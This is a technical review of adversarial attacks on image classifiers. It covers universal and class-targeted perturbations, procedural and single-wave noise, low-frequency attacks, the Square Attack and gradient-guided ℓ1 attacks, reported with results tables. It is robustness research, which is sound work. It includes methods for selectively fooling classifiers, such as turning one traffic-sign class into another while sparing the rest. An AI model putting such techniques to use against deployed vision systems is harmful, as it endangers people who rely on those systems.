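Later work found the same structure with other methods. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that the singular values of ordinary one-step gradient perturbations also fall quickly. They fell more slowly for an adversarially trained MNIST network, so its image-specific perturbations had less in common. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) computes the input directions that most change the output of a network's hidden layers. This method produced fairly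 good universal patterns from a small number of images.

Each network has many such patterns. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images, they got patterns for GoogLeNet that were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines of at most 0.1, which they took as a sign of diversity. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, doubt that the cosine is the right measure, because patterns they made from different starting points for the same target class looked very similar.

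### Hiding some classes and sparing the rest

Someone is likely to notice a pattern that makes nearly every answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for one that hides a chosen group of classes and leaves the others readable. Their loss, the quantity that the search tries to make small, has one part for each aim:

L = α · max(m(x₁ + v), 0) + β · (−log p(x₂ + v)).

Here v is the pattern, x₁ is an image from a hidden class and m is its margin. The image x₂ comes from a class that should stay readable, and p is the probability that the network gives to its original answer. The weights α and β are both 1 in the main experiments.

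For an image from a hidden class, a margin of 2 adds 2 to the loss. Any margin below zero adds nothing, so once the network gets the image wrong, pushing it further doesn't lower the loss. For an image from any other class, the loss is 0.11 when the network gives its original answer a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. At every step, half the images come from the hidden classes and half from the rest.

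The second part of the loss is needed to limit the damage to other classes. Zhang and colleagues tried to hide five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images like CIFAR-10. When they trained the pattern only on images from those five classes, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 2.0% on the hidden classes, but also from 70.4% to 16.8% on the other 95. With both parts of the loss, accuracy was 16.4% on the hidden classes and 53.1% on the rest.

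The table shows accuracy before and after adding the pattern, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10 for the CIFAR images and 15 for ImageNet.

| Images and network | Hidden classes | Accuracy on hidden classes | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 3 of 10 | 88.8% → 6.5% | 92.9% → 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 5 of 10 | 90.9% → 9.4% | 92.4% → 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 7 of 10 | 90.8% → 9.5% | 93.6% → 88.9% |
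| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 5 of 100 | 61.8% → 20.0% | 70.6% → 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 10 of 100 | 68.1% → 27.0% | 70.4% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 20 of 100 | 68.2% → 33.0% | 70.7% → 48.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 3 aircraft classes | 86.0% → 7.3% | 78.3% → 62.2% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 3 classes of space objects | 56.7% → 36.7% | 71.6% → 53.1% |

On CIFAR-100, hiding more classes makes the pattern worse at both tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that it separates the two groups best when it hides at most about 10 classes or more than 90, and less well in between. On CIFAR-10, hiding more classes does less harm to the readable ones. This is probably because pushing images towards a readable class hides the other classes without harming that one. If only three classes have to stay readable, the push does little harm, because it affects only two other readable classes.

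How well a pattern works also depends on which classes it is meant to hide. On ResNet-20, accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes fell to 82.2% when the first five classes were hidden and to 73.5% when the last five were. With a pattern meant to hide the five kinds of flower in CIFAR-100, accuracy was nearly the same on flowers (44.6%) as on the other classes (45.7%). With a pattern meant to hide the five classes of large natural scenes, accuracy was 10.8% on those classes and 57.6% on the others.

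Across the 20 ImageNet tests (four networks, each with five groups of three hidden classes), accuracy fell by an average of 50 percentage points for the hidden classes and 17 for the rest. There are 997 other classes, so most of the additional errors are in classes the attacker wanted to spare. With 50 images per class, the pattern would cause about 76 more errors in the hidden classes and about 8,600 in the others. Plain noise could account for some of this damage, although Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet lost only five points to random noise of up to 8/255.

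A pattern's effect also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues made a pattern on VGG-16 to hide aircraft. It reduced accuracy on aircraft by 69 points on VGG-16 but by less than one point on ResNet-152. The pattern they made on ResNet-152 reduced accuracy on aircraft by 55 points on VGG-16, and reduced accuracy on all other classes by 25 points.

### Turning one class into another

In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also chose which wrong answer the network should give. Their pattern is meant to make the network classify one class, such as "turn right" signs, as another chosen class, such as "turn left". They combined masking with generation by splitting the first part of the loss into a term that lowers the original class's score and a term that raises the target's. The second term has no further effect once the target leads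 by a set amount.

Benz and colleagues tested ten randomly chosen pairs of classes on each of five datasets, with an ℓ∞ limit of 15. On ImageNet, the patterns caused the classifier to label an average of about 75% of source-class images as the target class, along with 16% of images from all other classes. On CIFAR-10, the averages were about 80% and 22%. The separation was clearest on German traffic signs, where one pattern changed the label to the target class for every sign in the source class and less than 2% of the others. They suggest that traffic signs are easier because signs of the same class look so alike.

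The figures for the other classes count only images that the classifier assigned to the target class. They omit images that the pattern moved to a third class, so they understate how often the pattern caused errors on the other classes.

Raising the weight on the second part of the loss makes the attack less noticeable but also less successful. In an ImageNet test on ResNet-50, a weight of 0.1 converted 98% of the source class and 60.6% of other images. A weight of 2 converted 90% and 9%, and at a weight of 10 the attack stopped working. Converting a single class is harder than converting all of them. When Benz and colleagues left out the second part of the loss, the pattern sent 74.5% of other ImageNet images and 98.7% of other CIFAR-10 images to the target.

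### What a pattern loses by fitting many images

Park and colleagues used projected gradient descent to make both universal and image-specific perturbations for the same target classes, then compared them. They mostly used a ResNet-18 and a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, such as bird, feline and truck. With an ℓ2 limit of 6 on the 0–1 scale, image-specific perturbations produced the target class for every training image, while universal perturbations did so for only a fraction of the images.

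Magnified image-specific perturbations look like static, but the universal ones contain bird shapes, cat and dog heads, and outlines of cars. To test whether these shapes matter, Park and colleagues cut 64 randomly placed squares of 80×80 pixels out of each pattern and applied them one at a time, scaled to equal length. The squares that most often produced the target class also looked most like it.

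Universal patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted, while shifting an image-specific perturbation by more than eight pixels reduced its success to 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. A pattern made to work on nearly all photographs should work on both a photograph and a shifted copy of it. Shifting the photograph one way is much like shifting the pattern the other way, so the pattern should also work when it is shifted.

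Universal perturbations have more recognisable patterns than image-specific ones, but a network trained on them learns less that applies to ordinary images. Park and colleagues showed this with the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network learns from perturbed images labelled with the target class. The network reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary test images when trained with image-specific perturbations, but only 23.2% with universal ones. A version with an ℓ∞ limit and the next class as the label gave 19.1%, still above chance, so faint traces of robust features can't account for everything the network learned.

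They then varied the number of images that share a perturbation.

| Images sharing one perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Most of the loss occurs by 32 images, but recognisable shapes become obvious only at around 64. The loss may occur because a shared pattern has to leave out predictive details that work only in combination with a particular image. This seems more likely than the images dividing the budget between them. Park and colleagues tested that possibility by halving the budget of the image-specific perturbations, and accuracy was 76.6%, no lower than before.

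Universal perturbations were also less likely to transfer to another network. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a pattern made on VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on at least 53% of images, because the two studies counted success differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of answer. Park and colleagues counted only images that the other network classified as the chosen target, and only if the perturbation had worked on the original network. A pattern can therefore fool many networks without making them all give the same wrong answer.

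### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods need fewer images to train a pattern. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that a pattern trained on 500 samples fooled AlexNet on 96% of images, compared with 49% for the original algorithm. The pattern also fooled four other convolutional networks on 34% to 63% of images.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) also tested universal attacks on vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and learn which squares to relate to one another. The table shows ImageNet accuracy under three of the attacks. The second exploits the way a network's last layers group images of the same class together, and the third uses no training images. DINO and MoCoV3 are training methods that use no labels.

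| Network | Clean | Original algorithm | Last-layer attack | Attack without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 76.1% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 42.5% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 75.3% | 15.2% | 2.3% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 24.3% | 3.1% | 57.4% |
| Transformer (ViT-B), DINO | 78.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 77.5% |
| Transformer (ViT-B), MoCoV3 | 76.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 76.3% |

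The attack without images barely affects the transformers, perhaps because Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt it from a version designed for convolutional networks. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), a paper on 3D vision, also cites studies that found that such attacks have limited effect on transformers. But the original algorithm hurts both transformers more than any of the three ResNets, so the architecture offers little protection.

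An image-specific attack in the same study reduced all five networks to 0% accuracy. This attack minimises the size of each perturbation instead of keeping to a fixed limit, so the comparison doesn't show how much less effective a universal perturbation is at equal size. The networks are also older than the study, as DINO and MoCoV3 both date from 2021.

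## Patterned noise made without the model's gradients

Universal perturbations look more regular than image-specific ones, and some of their effect might come from that regularity alone. The comparisons above can't test this, because their random noise changes each coordinate independently. A better test is to use random patterns that are generated without using the model but are regular from one pixel to the next.

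### What a small filter does to noise and to stripes

The first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters at every position in the image. A 3×3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring pixel values by nine weights and adds the products. As with a linear classifier's score, a perturbation that moves every pixel up or down by ε changes the filter's output most where its signs all match those of the weights or are all opposite to them.

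The table shows the effect on two filters applied to a greyscale image. The brightness filter has nine weights of 1, and the line filter has columns of −1, 2 and −1, so it responds to thin vertical lines. For the random patterns, the figures are root-mean-square changes.

| Pattern (every pixel changes by ε) | Brightness filter | Line filter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform block | 9ε | 0 |
| Vertical stripes, alternating signs | 3ε | 12ε |
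| Vertical stripes, random signs | 5.2ε | 7.3ε |
| Independent random signs | 3ε | 4.2ε |

Independent pixel changes mostly cancel. At any one position, they have a 2 in 512 chance of producing the line filter's maximum response, so they produce it at about four of the 900 positions where the filter fits inside a 32×32 image. Alternating stripes produce it at all 900. Later layers combine the outputs from neighbouring positions, so independent noise can cancel further there. But no pattern suits every filter, and a uniform block has no effect on the line filter.

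The correlation between neighbouring pixels measures this regularity. It is 1 if neighbours always change together, −1 if they always change in opposite directions, and 0 on average for independent noise. Alternating vertical stripes have a correlation of 1 between vertical neighbours and −1 between horizontal neighbours.

Any perturbation is a sum of waves that extend across the whole image, each a regular series of light and dark bands. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark pairs that fit across the image. Low-frequency waves change gradually over many pixels, while the highest-frequency waves alternate from pixel to pixel. Noise drawn independently for each pixel is on average equally strong at every frequency, but photographs are strongest at low frequencies.

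### Procedural noise

Graphics programmers use formulas called procedural noise to draw natural-looking textures. Perlin noise starts with random slopes at the points of a grid and interpolates smoothly between them. Gabor noise adds together many copies of a small, blurred patch of stripes, each placed at a random point. A few parameters, such as the width and direction of the stripes, determine how the pattern looks.

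Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, generated 1,000 Gabor patterns with random parameters and 1,000 patterns of independent random signs, all with an ℓ∞ limit of 12 on the 0–255 scale. They added each pattern to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often the network's prediction changed. The table gives the median over the patterns.

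| Network | Independent signs | Random Gabor pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 21.0% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Inception v3 | 13.2% | 34.9% |

Regularity alone therefore roughly doubles the number of changed answers, or somewhat more than doubles it. The comparison favours the independent noise, which has a larger ℓ2 length because it uses the full budget at every coordinate, while a Gabor pattern varies smoothly between −12 and 12. ResNet-50 is more sensitive than VGG-19 to independent noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise.

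An earlier study by Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018), *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, lets us separate the effect of structure from that of querying the model. It used 1,000 Perlin patterns, 1,000 Gabor patterns and 10,000 patterns of independent signs, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16. The table shows the error rates of Inception v3, which include the 22.3% of photographs that it misclassifies without noise.

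| Noise | Typical pattern | Best single pattern for all images | Best pattern for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | 27.0% | 27.9% | 46.8% |
| Gabor | 49.1% | 61.8% | 89.2% |
| Perlin | 57.7% | 73.2% | 93.6% |

The results in the first column require no access to the model, but the other two columns require querying it to find which patterns work. Replacing independent noise with a typical Perlin pattern adds 31 percentage points. Choosing the best Perlin pattern adds another 16, and choosing separately for each photograph adds 20 more.

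Querying helps much less with independent noise. Patterns of independent signs work about equally well, so picking the best of 10,000 raises the error rate by less than a percentage point. Even picking the best one for each photograph produces a lower error rate than a typical Perlin pattern used without queries.

Some patterns fool networks by resembling an object. Networks often classified photographs with Perlin noise as "brain coral", "maze" or "shower curtain". Resemblance can't be the main explanation, though, because for about 80% of Perlin patterns, no single label was given to more than 10% of the photographs. Co and colleagues think the patterns disturb simple features that networks detect in their early layers, where many filters look like small patches of Gabor noise.

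### Single waves

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, give a mathematical reason to expect convolutional networks to be sensitive to waves. A convolutional filter can change a wave's strength but not its frequency. If a network consisted only of such filters, with no activation functions, and treated opposite edges of the image as joined, the perturbation that most changed its output would be a single wave, at the frequency that the layers together amplify most. Real networks have activation functions, so this is a reason to test waves but doesn't prove that they fool real networks.

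They tested one wave on four ImageNet networks. They chose its frequency by trying every frequency on a batch of images and taking the one that changed the most predictions on average. The table shows the share of predictions that changed.

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ limit | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 10/255 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Independent noise | 20/255 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
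| Single wave | 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Single wave | 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Learned universal pattern | 10/255 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

The independent noise is drawn uniformly from the range its limit allows, so its Euclidean length is below the maximum for that limit. But at 20/255 it is longer than any perturbation within 10/255, and it still changes fewer than half as many answers as the 10/255 wave.

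For the last row, Tsuzuku and Sato used whichever of the patterns published by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked best on each network. Those patterns were made for other networks, on which they changed 78% to 94% of answers at the same limit. A single wave therefore has a large part of the effect of a learned pattern, but far from all of it.

The attacker needs queries to choose the wave, but only has to choose two numbers, its horizontal and vertical frequencies. The same wave worked on all four architectures, so an attacker could choose it on one network and reuse it on another.

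On CIFAR-10, the most effective wave for each of four convolutional networks changed 51% to 82% of answers at 10/255, compared with 5% to 8% for independent noise. Waves had almost no effect on three of the four networks trained on MNIST. Fully connected networks were mostly much less sensitive to waves. Because these networks have no convolution filters, this result supports the explanation based on filters.

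### Noise limited to low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, drew noise only from the lowest frequencies of the transform that JPEG compression uses to break images into waves. With a ratio of 1/8, they kept the lowest 28 of 224 frequencies in each direction. This left waves at least about 16 pixels long and reduced the number of dimensions from 150,528 to 2,352.

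In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, low-frequency noise fooled a ResNet-50 more often than independent noise of the same ℓ2 length. This held at every ratio tested, and a ratio of about 1/8 worked best.

They also restricted a gradient attack to these frequencies. At a ratio of 1/8, which leaves 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack still fooled the network on every image, with perturbations about 1.6 times as long as those of the unrestricted attack. By the rule of Fawzi and colleagues, an attack restricted to a random 1/64 of the dimensions would need perturbations 8 times as long, so the low frequencies are much more useful than an equal number of random directions. If the boundary is flat, the factor of 1.6 means that about 40% of the gradient's squared length lies in these frequencies, and random noise confined to them would need only about a fifth of the length of independent noise.

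Going lower costs more. The gradient attack succeeded on 95.5% of images at a ratio of 1/16 and on 56% at 1/32.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) also tested whether the advantage comes simply from searching fewer dimensions. It compared attacks restricted to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, and the low-frequency attacks worked best against defended ImageNet models. The result did not hold on CIFAR-10, which the paper attributes to the narrower range of frequencies in 32×32 images.

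Attacks that query the model also need fewer queries when they use low-frequency noise. Guo and colleagues used it in two existing attacks and cut the number of queries by a factor of two to four. Newer attacks still use it, for example *GSBA^K* (2025), which draws its noise from the lowest 6.25% of frequencies.

Co and colleagues note, however, that low-frequency patterns tend to be easier to see than high-frequency patterns of equal norm, so part of their advantage may disappear if the aim is to escape notice.

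### Which frequencies do the most harm

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) added one wave at a time to images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. Every wave had the same ℓ2 length within a dataset, 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. Ordinary networks were very sensitive to every frequency except the lowest ones. Tsuzuku and Sato likewise found that middle frequencies did the most harm to ImageNet networks. Both findings count against the idea, which the results above might suggest, that low frequencies are the weak point of image classifiers.

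The disagreement is partly about what counts as a "low" frequency. The low frequencies that worked best for Guo and colleagues include waves with up to about 14 cycles across the image, well above the very lowest.

How a network is trained affects which noise frequencies cause it to make errors. Yin and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarially were much more robust to high-frequency noise than an ordinary network, but slightly less robust to noise at the lowest frequencies. When they restricted noise of length 8 to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the others.

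The same trade-off appears with simulated fog, which consists mostly of low-frequency changes. The ordinary network classified 90% of foggy images correctly, compared with 72% for the noise-trained network and 73% for the adversarially trained one. A network trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, reached 95%, so improving robustness to high-frequency changes doesn't have to reduce robustness to low-frequency ones.

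Optimised perturbations shift in the same way. They were spread fairly evenly over all frequencies against an ordinary network but concentrated at low frequencies against the adversarially trained one. In the 2018 study of procedural noise, wide Gabor stripes caused more errors than narrow ones on every network. The link was strongest for the adversarially trained network, with a correlation of 0.90 between stripe spacing and error rate. Sensitivity to low frequencies therefore describes the weakness of adversarially trained networks better than that of ordinary ones.

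Removing high frequencies is therefore a poor defence. JPEG compression does roughly that, and Guo and colleagues got past it with low-frequency perturbations.

Frequency alone doesn't determine how a change affects a network, either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%.

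*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) measures sensitivity directly by breaking the gradient into frequencies. The sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset, training method and architecture, so those found in one network may not be the same in another.

Most of the frequency measurements above come from convolutional networks of 2019 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about transformers. Zheng and colleagues report that ViT-B/16, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, both resist query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Convolution alone therefore can't explain the difference, which they attribute to smoother decision boundaries. They also find that perturbations transfer more readily between models trained with the same strategy, and link this to the frequencies the models rely on.

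### Why the Square Attack uses squares and stripes

The Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, combines regular patterns with queries. It is a score-based attack and one of the four in AutoAttack. Its ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose +ε or −ε for each colour in it.
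3. Query the model, and keep the change if it lowers the margin.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model gives a wrong answer.

On a 224×224 image, the sides of the squares shrink from 50 pixels to 3 over 10,000 queries.

The attack uses squares because a filter can respond fully only if the change covers all the pixels it reads. If the attacker changes 36 pixels and the network has 3×3 filters, a 6×6 square fully covers 16 filter positions, a 4×9 rectangle 14, and a 3×12 rectangle only 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that shapes as close as possible to a square always cover the most positions.

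Using one sign per colour throughout the square relies on gradients tending to have the same sign over small regions. If the gradient is constant over a 50×50 square, a uniform change moves the margin about 50 times as much as signs chosen independently for each pixel would. Andriushchenko and colleagues give no such derivation for the stripes, which they chose because they found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them. The stripes don't fit the low-frequency account well, since their colours vary at random from column to column and the pattern therefore contains all horizontal frequencies.

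To find out how much each choice contributes, they attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13/255.

| Pixels changed at each step | Signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Independent noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
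| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Independent noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into squares reduces the average number of queries the most, and using one sign per colour halves it again. The starting stripes mainly help with the easier images, which is why they lower the median more than the average. These differences are unlikely to be luck, because the full attack's average varied by only about 2 queries over ten runs.

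Every version in the table fooled the network on all the images within 10,000 queries, so an attacker allowed that many doesn't need regular patterns, which mainly reduce the number of queries. At the same perturbation limit, the median for a VGG-16 network was one query, so random stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. With a limit of 4/255, which makes the perturbations nearly invisible, the medians rose to 115 queries for VGG and 213 for ResNet-50. Structure can account for much of the attack's success when the perturbation limit is large, but at small limits the attack depends far more on the model's outputs.

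With enough queries, the attack can match methods that use gradients, even on robust models. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each reduced accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack. Under an ℓ2 limit of 2, a single run reduced the same network's accuracy to 16.7%, while PGD with 100 restarts reduced it only to 59.8%, because the network's gradients are unreliable for finding perturbations that fool it.

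## When the position of the changed pixels can matter

The norm that limits the perturbation is the first factor in how much an attacker gains by choosing which pixels to change, as we can see with a linear score.

### Four weights under three norms

Suppose the margin has the gradient (4, 2, 1, 1), so lowering the first coordinate by one unit lowers the margin by 4. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets each coordinate change by up to 1, regardless of how much the others change. The attacker therefore does best by lowering all four by 1, which lowers the margin by 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8. The attacker doesn't have to choose which coordinates to change.

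An ℓ1 budget of 4 allows the same perturbation, which again lowers the margin by 8. But this budget limits only the total change across coordinates, so all of it can go to one. Using it all on the first coordinate lowers the margin by 16, while using it on one of the two weakest lowers the margin by only 4. The position of the change therefore makes up to a fourfold difference at equal size.

The ℓ2 norm lies between these cases. The best perturbation points against the gradient, as the earlier calculation with angles showed, so the sizes of the changes are proportional to the weights. For a perturbation of length 2, the same as the even perturbation's, the best changes are 1.71, 0.85, 0.43 and 0.43, which lower the margin by 2 × √22 = 9.38. Spreading the change evenly and putting it all on the first coordinate both lower the margin by 8, so a poor choice weakens the attack much less than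 under ℓ1, unless the attacker avoids the coordinates with large weights altogether.

An attacker who confines an ℓ2 perturbation to one region can use only the part of the gradient that lies there, much as if the perturbation were restricted to a few random directions. If the region holds a quarter of the gradient's squared length, the perturbation has to be twice as long as an unrestricted one to have the same effect.

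### What a cap on each coordinate changes

An ℓ1 budget usually comes with a cap on each coordinate, if only because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, prove that the best attack on a linear score under such caps changes the strongest coordinate up to its cap, then the next strongest, and so on until the budget runs out. Moving a small amount t of change from a coordinate with weight 1 to one with weight 4 lowers the margin by another 3t, so a weaker coordinate is never the better choice while a stronger one has room.

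The table applies this rule to the four weights, with an ℓ1 budget of 4. The last column shows the result when the attacker uses the whole budget but fills the weakest coordinates first.

| Cap per coordinate | Best changes | Margin falls by | Worst placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 8 |

With a cap of 1, the budget fills every coordinate, and the problem is the same as under the ℓ∞ budget.

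Croce and Hein mostly use an ℓ1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 and limit each pixel value only to its valid range. For an image with random pixel values, they calculate that the best single step changes more than 24 coordinates on average, still under 1% of the image's 3,072. Changing so few at a time would make a search slow, so their attack, ℓ1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of the coordinates at each step and changes fewer as the search goes on.

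### Guiding an attack with a gradient map

In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) test how much placement matters when the change at each pixel is tightly capped. They are two of the three researchers behind the study of concentrated ℓ1 perturbations described earlier. They limit the average change per coordinate to 4/255, or a total ℓ1 budget of about 48 for a CIFAR-10 image, and draw the pixel caps at random with a mean of 12/255 and a standard deviation of 2/255.

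Their attack uses a map of the image's most important locations. They compute the gradient of the true class's score once, on the clean image, and average its absolute values over each pixel's three colours. After trimming extreme values, they scale the map so that its mean is 1. The attack then maximises the usual classification loss plus a reward:

λ · Σ (Mᵢ − 1)|δᵢ| / (d · b).

Here Mᵢ is the importance of coordinate i, δᵢ is its change, and d · b is the total budget. (The actual formula uses a smooth approximation of |δᵢ|.) A unit of change counts +2 at a location with importance 3 and −0.5 at one with importance 0.5, and the constant λ sets how strongly this weighting guides the attack. The map doesn't change the budget or the caps, so the guided attack can choose from exactly the same perturbations as an unguided one.

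Shirian and Vadaei compared the guided attack with three gradient attacks under the same limits, on ten models trained to resist attacks. Two of the gradient attacks are versions of APGD, which is projected gradient descent with an automatically adjusted step size. The third is PMA, which is based on the gap between class probabilities. The table shows the highest success rate among the three gradient attacks on each model, and the share of the guided perturbation in the most important tenth of locations.

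| Images and model | Best matched attack | Guided attack | Gain in points | Share in top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 10.3% | 18.0% | 7.7 | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 12.8% | 20.3% | 7.5 | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | 17.0% | 22.5% | 5.5 | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 28.4% | 35.4% | 7.0 | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-S12 | 30.8% | 33.4% | 2.5 | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 25.4% | 32.5% | 7.2 | 26.2% |
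| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 27.0% | 42.9% | 15.9 | 21.6% |
| ImageNet, network by Peng and colleagues | 37.2% | 54.9% | 17.7 | 20.8% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B with convolutional stem | 34.1% | 44.0% | 9.9 | 19.4% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 28.2% | 36.0% | 7.8 | 19.2% |

The guided attack outperformed the others on every model, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. Even the smallest gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 3.1 points. The guided attack also used slightly less of the ℓ1 budget than the others, so a larger perturbation can't explain the gains.

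The matched attacks spread their perturbation almost evenly, with only 10.6% to 11.3% of it in the most important tenth of locations. A linear model suggests concentrating it instead. If each coordinate can change by at most 12/255 and the average change is 4/255, the best attack on a linear model changes the third of coordinates with the largest weights in absolute value by the full 12/255 and leaves the rest alone. This puts 30% of the perturbation in the top tenth. If the weights follow a bell curve, it lowers the margin about 1.9 times as much as an even spread.

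30% is also the most that the top tenth can hold when the caps are uniform and the budget is fully used. The 30.4% is possible because the caps vary and the attack left some of the budget unused. The guided attack was close to the limit on two of the CIFAR-10 models and well short of it on ImageNet. Yet the largest gains were on ImageNet, so the share in the top tenth doesn't predict how much guidance helps on a given model.

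### Separating concentration from location

Guidance concentrates the perturbation on fewer locations and also selects locations where the gradient is large. To separate these two effects, Shirian and Vadaei replaced the map with altered versions, using 1,000 images from each CIFAR dataset and 500 from ImageNet.

| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Share in top tenth, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
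| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% | 10.7% |
| Shuffled at random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 13.7% |
| Reversed | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% | 8.2% |
| Smoothed | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% | 24.7% |
| True gradient map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% | 29.1% |

A shuffled map, which contains no information about where the model is sensitive, adds 4 to 5 points. The true map adds another 5 to 10 points, so where the perturbation is placed appears to matter more than how concentrated it is on all three datasets.

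A linear score doesn't explain why the shuffled map helps. Randomly chosen coordinates have average weights, so concentrating the budget on them should on average do no better than spreading it evenly. Part of the explanation may be that the shuffled map raised the share in the top tenth from 10.7% to 13.7%. Perhaps the loss outweighs the reward wherever the loss gradient is strong, and some of the budget freed elsewhere ends up there. If so, the shuffled map doesn't completely isolate the effect of concentration. The reversed map is harder to explain. On CIFAR-10 it moved the perturbation away from the important locations and still helped as much as the shuffled map, while on ImageNet it did slightly worse than no map.

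More guidance is not always better, as the results for different values of λ show.

| Strength of guidance (λ) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, CIFAR-10 | 10.2% | 17.9% | 20.3% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 16.9% | 14.7% |
| Share in top tenth, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 24.3% | 26.6% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| Success, ImageNet | 24.0% | 32.6% | 36.8% | 40.8% | 41.2% | 43.0% | 41.0% |
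| Share in top tenth, ImageNet | 10.5% | 16.4% | 19.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% | 24.5% | 25.7% |

On CIFAR-10, success peaks at a λ of 0.35 and then falls by more than a quarter, although the share in the top tenth keeps rising towards the allocation that is best under the linear model. One likely reason is that the reward depends on the size of a change, not its sign. The attack starts from a random perturbation, and a strong reward enlarges changes at important locations even when they have the wrong sign. The map also describes only the clean image, while the gradient of a deep network shifts as the image changes.

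Shirian and Vadaei used 100 separate images per dataset to choose λ, settling on 0.5 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.2 for ImageNet. Their sweep of λ suggests that a stronger setting would have increased the gains on ImageNet. The main result also held in other checks. Guidance helped with all four loss functions they tried, and uniform caps of 12/255 gave the same success rates as the random ones.

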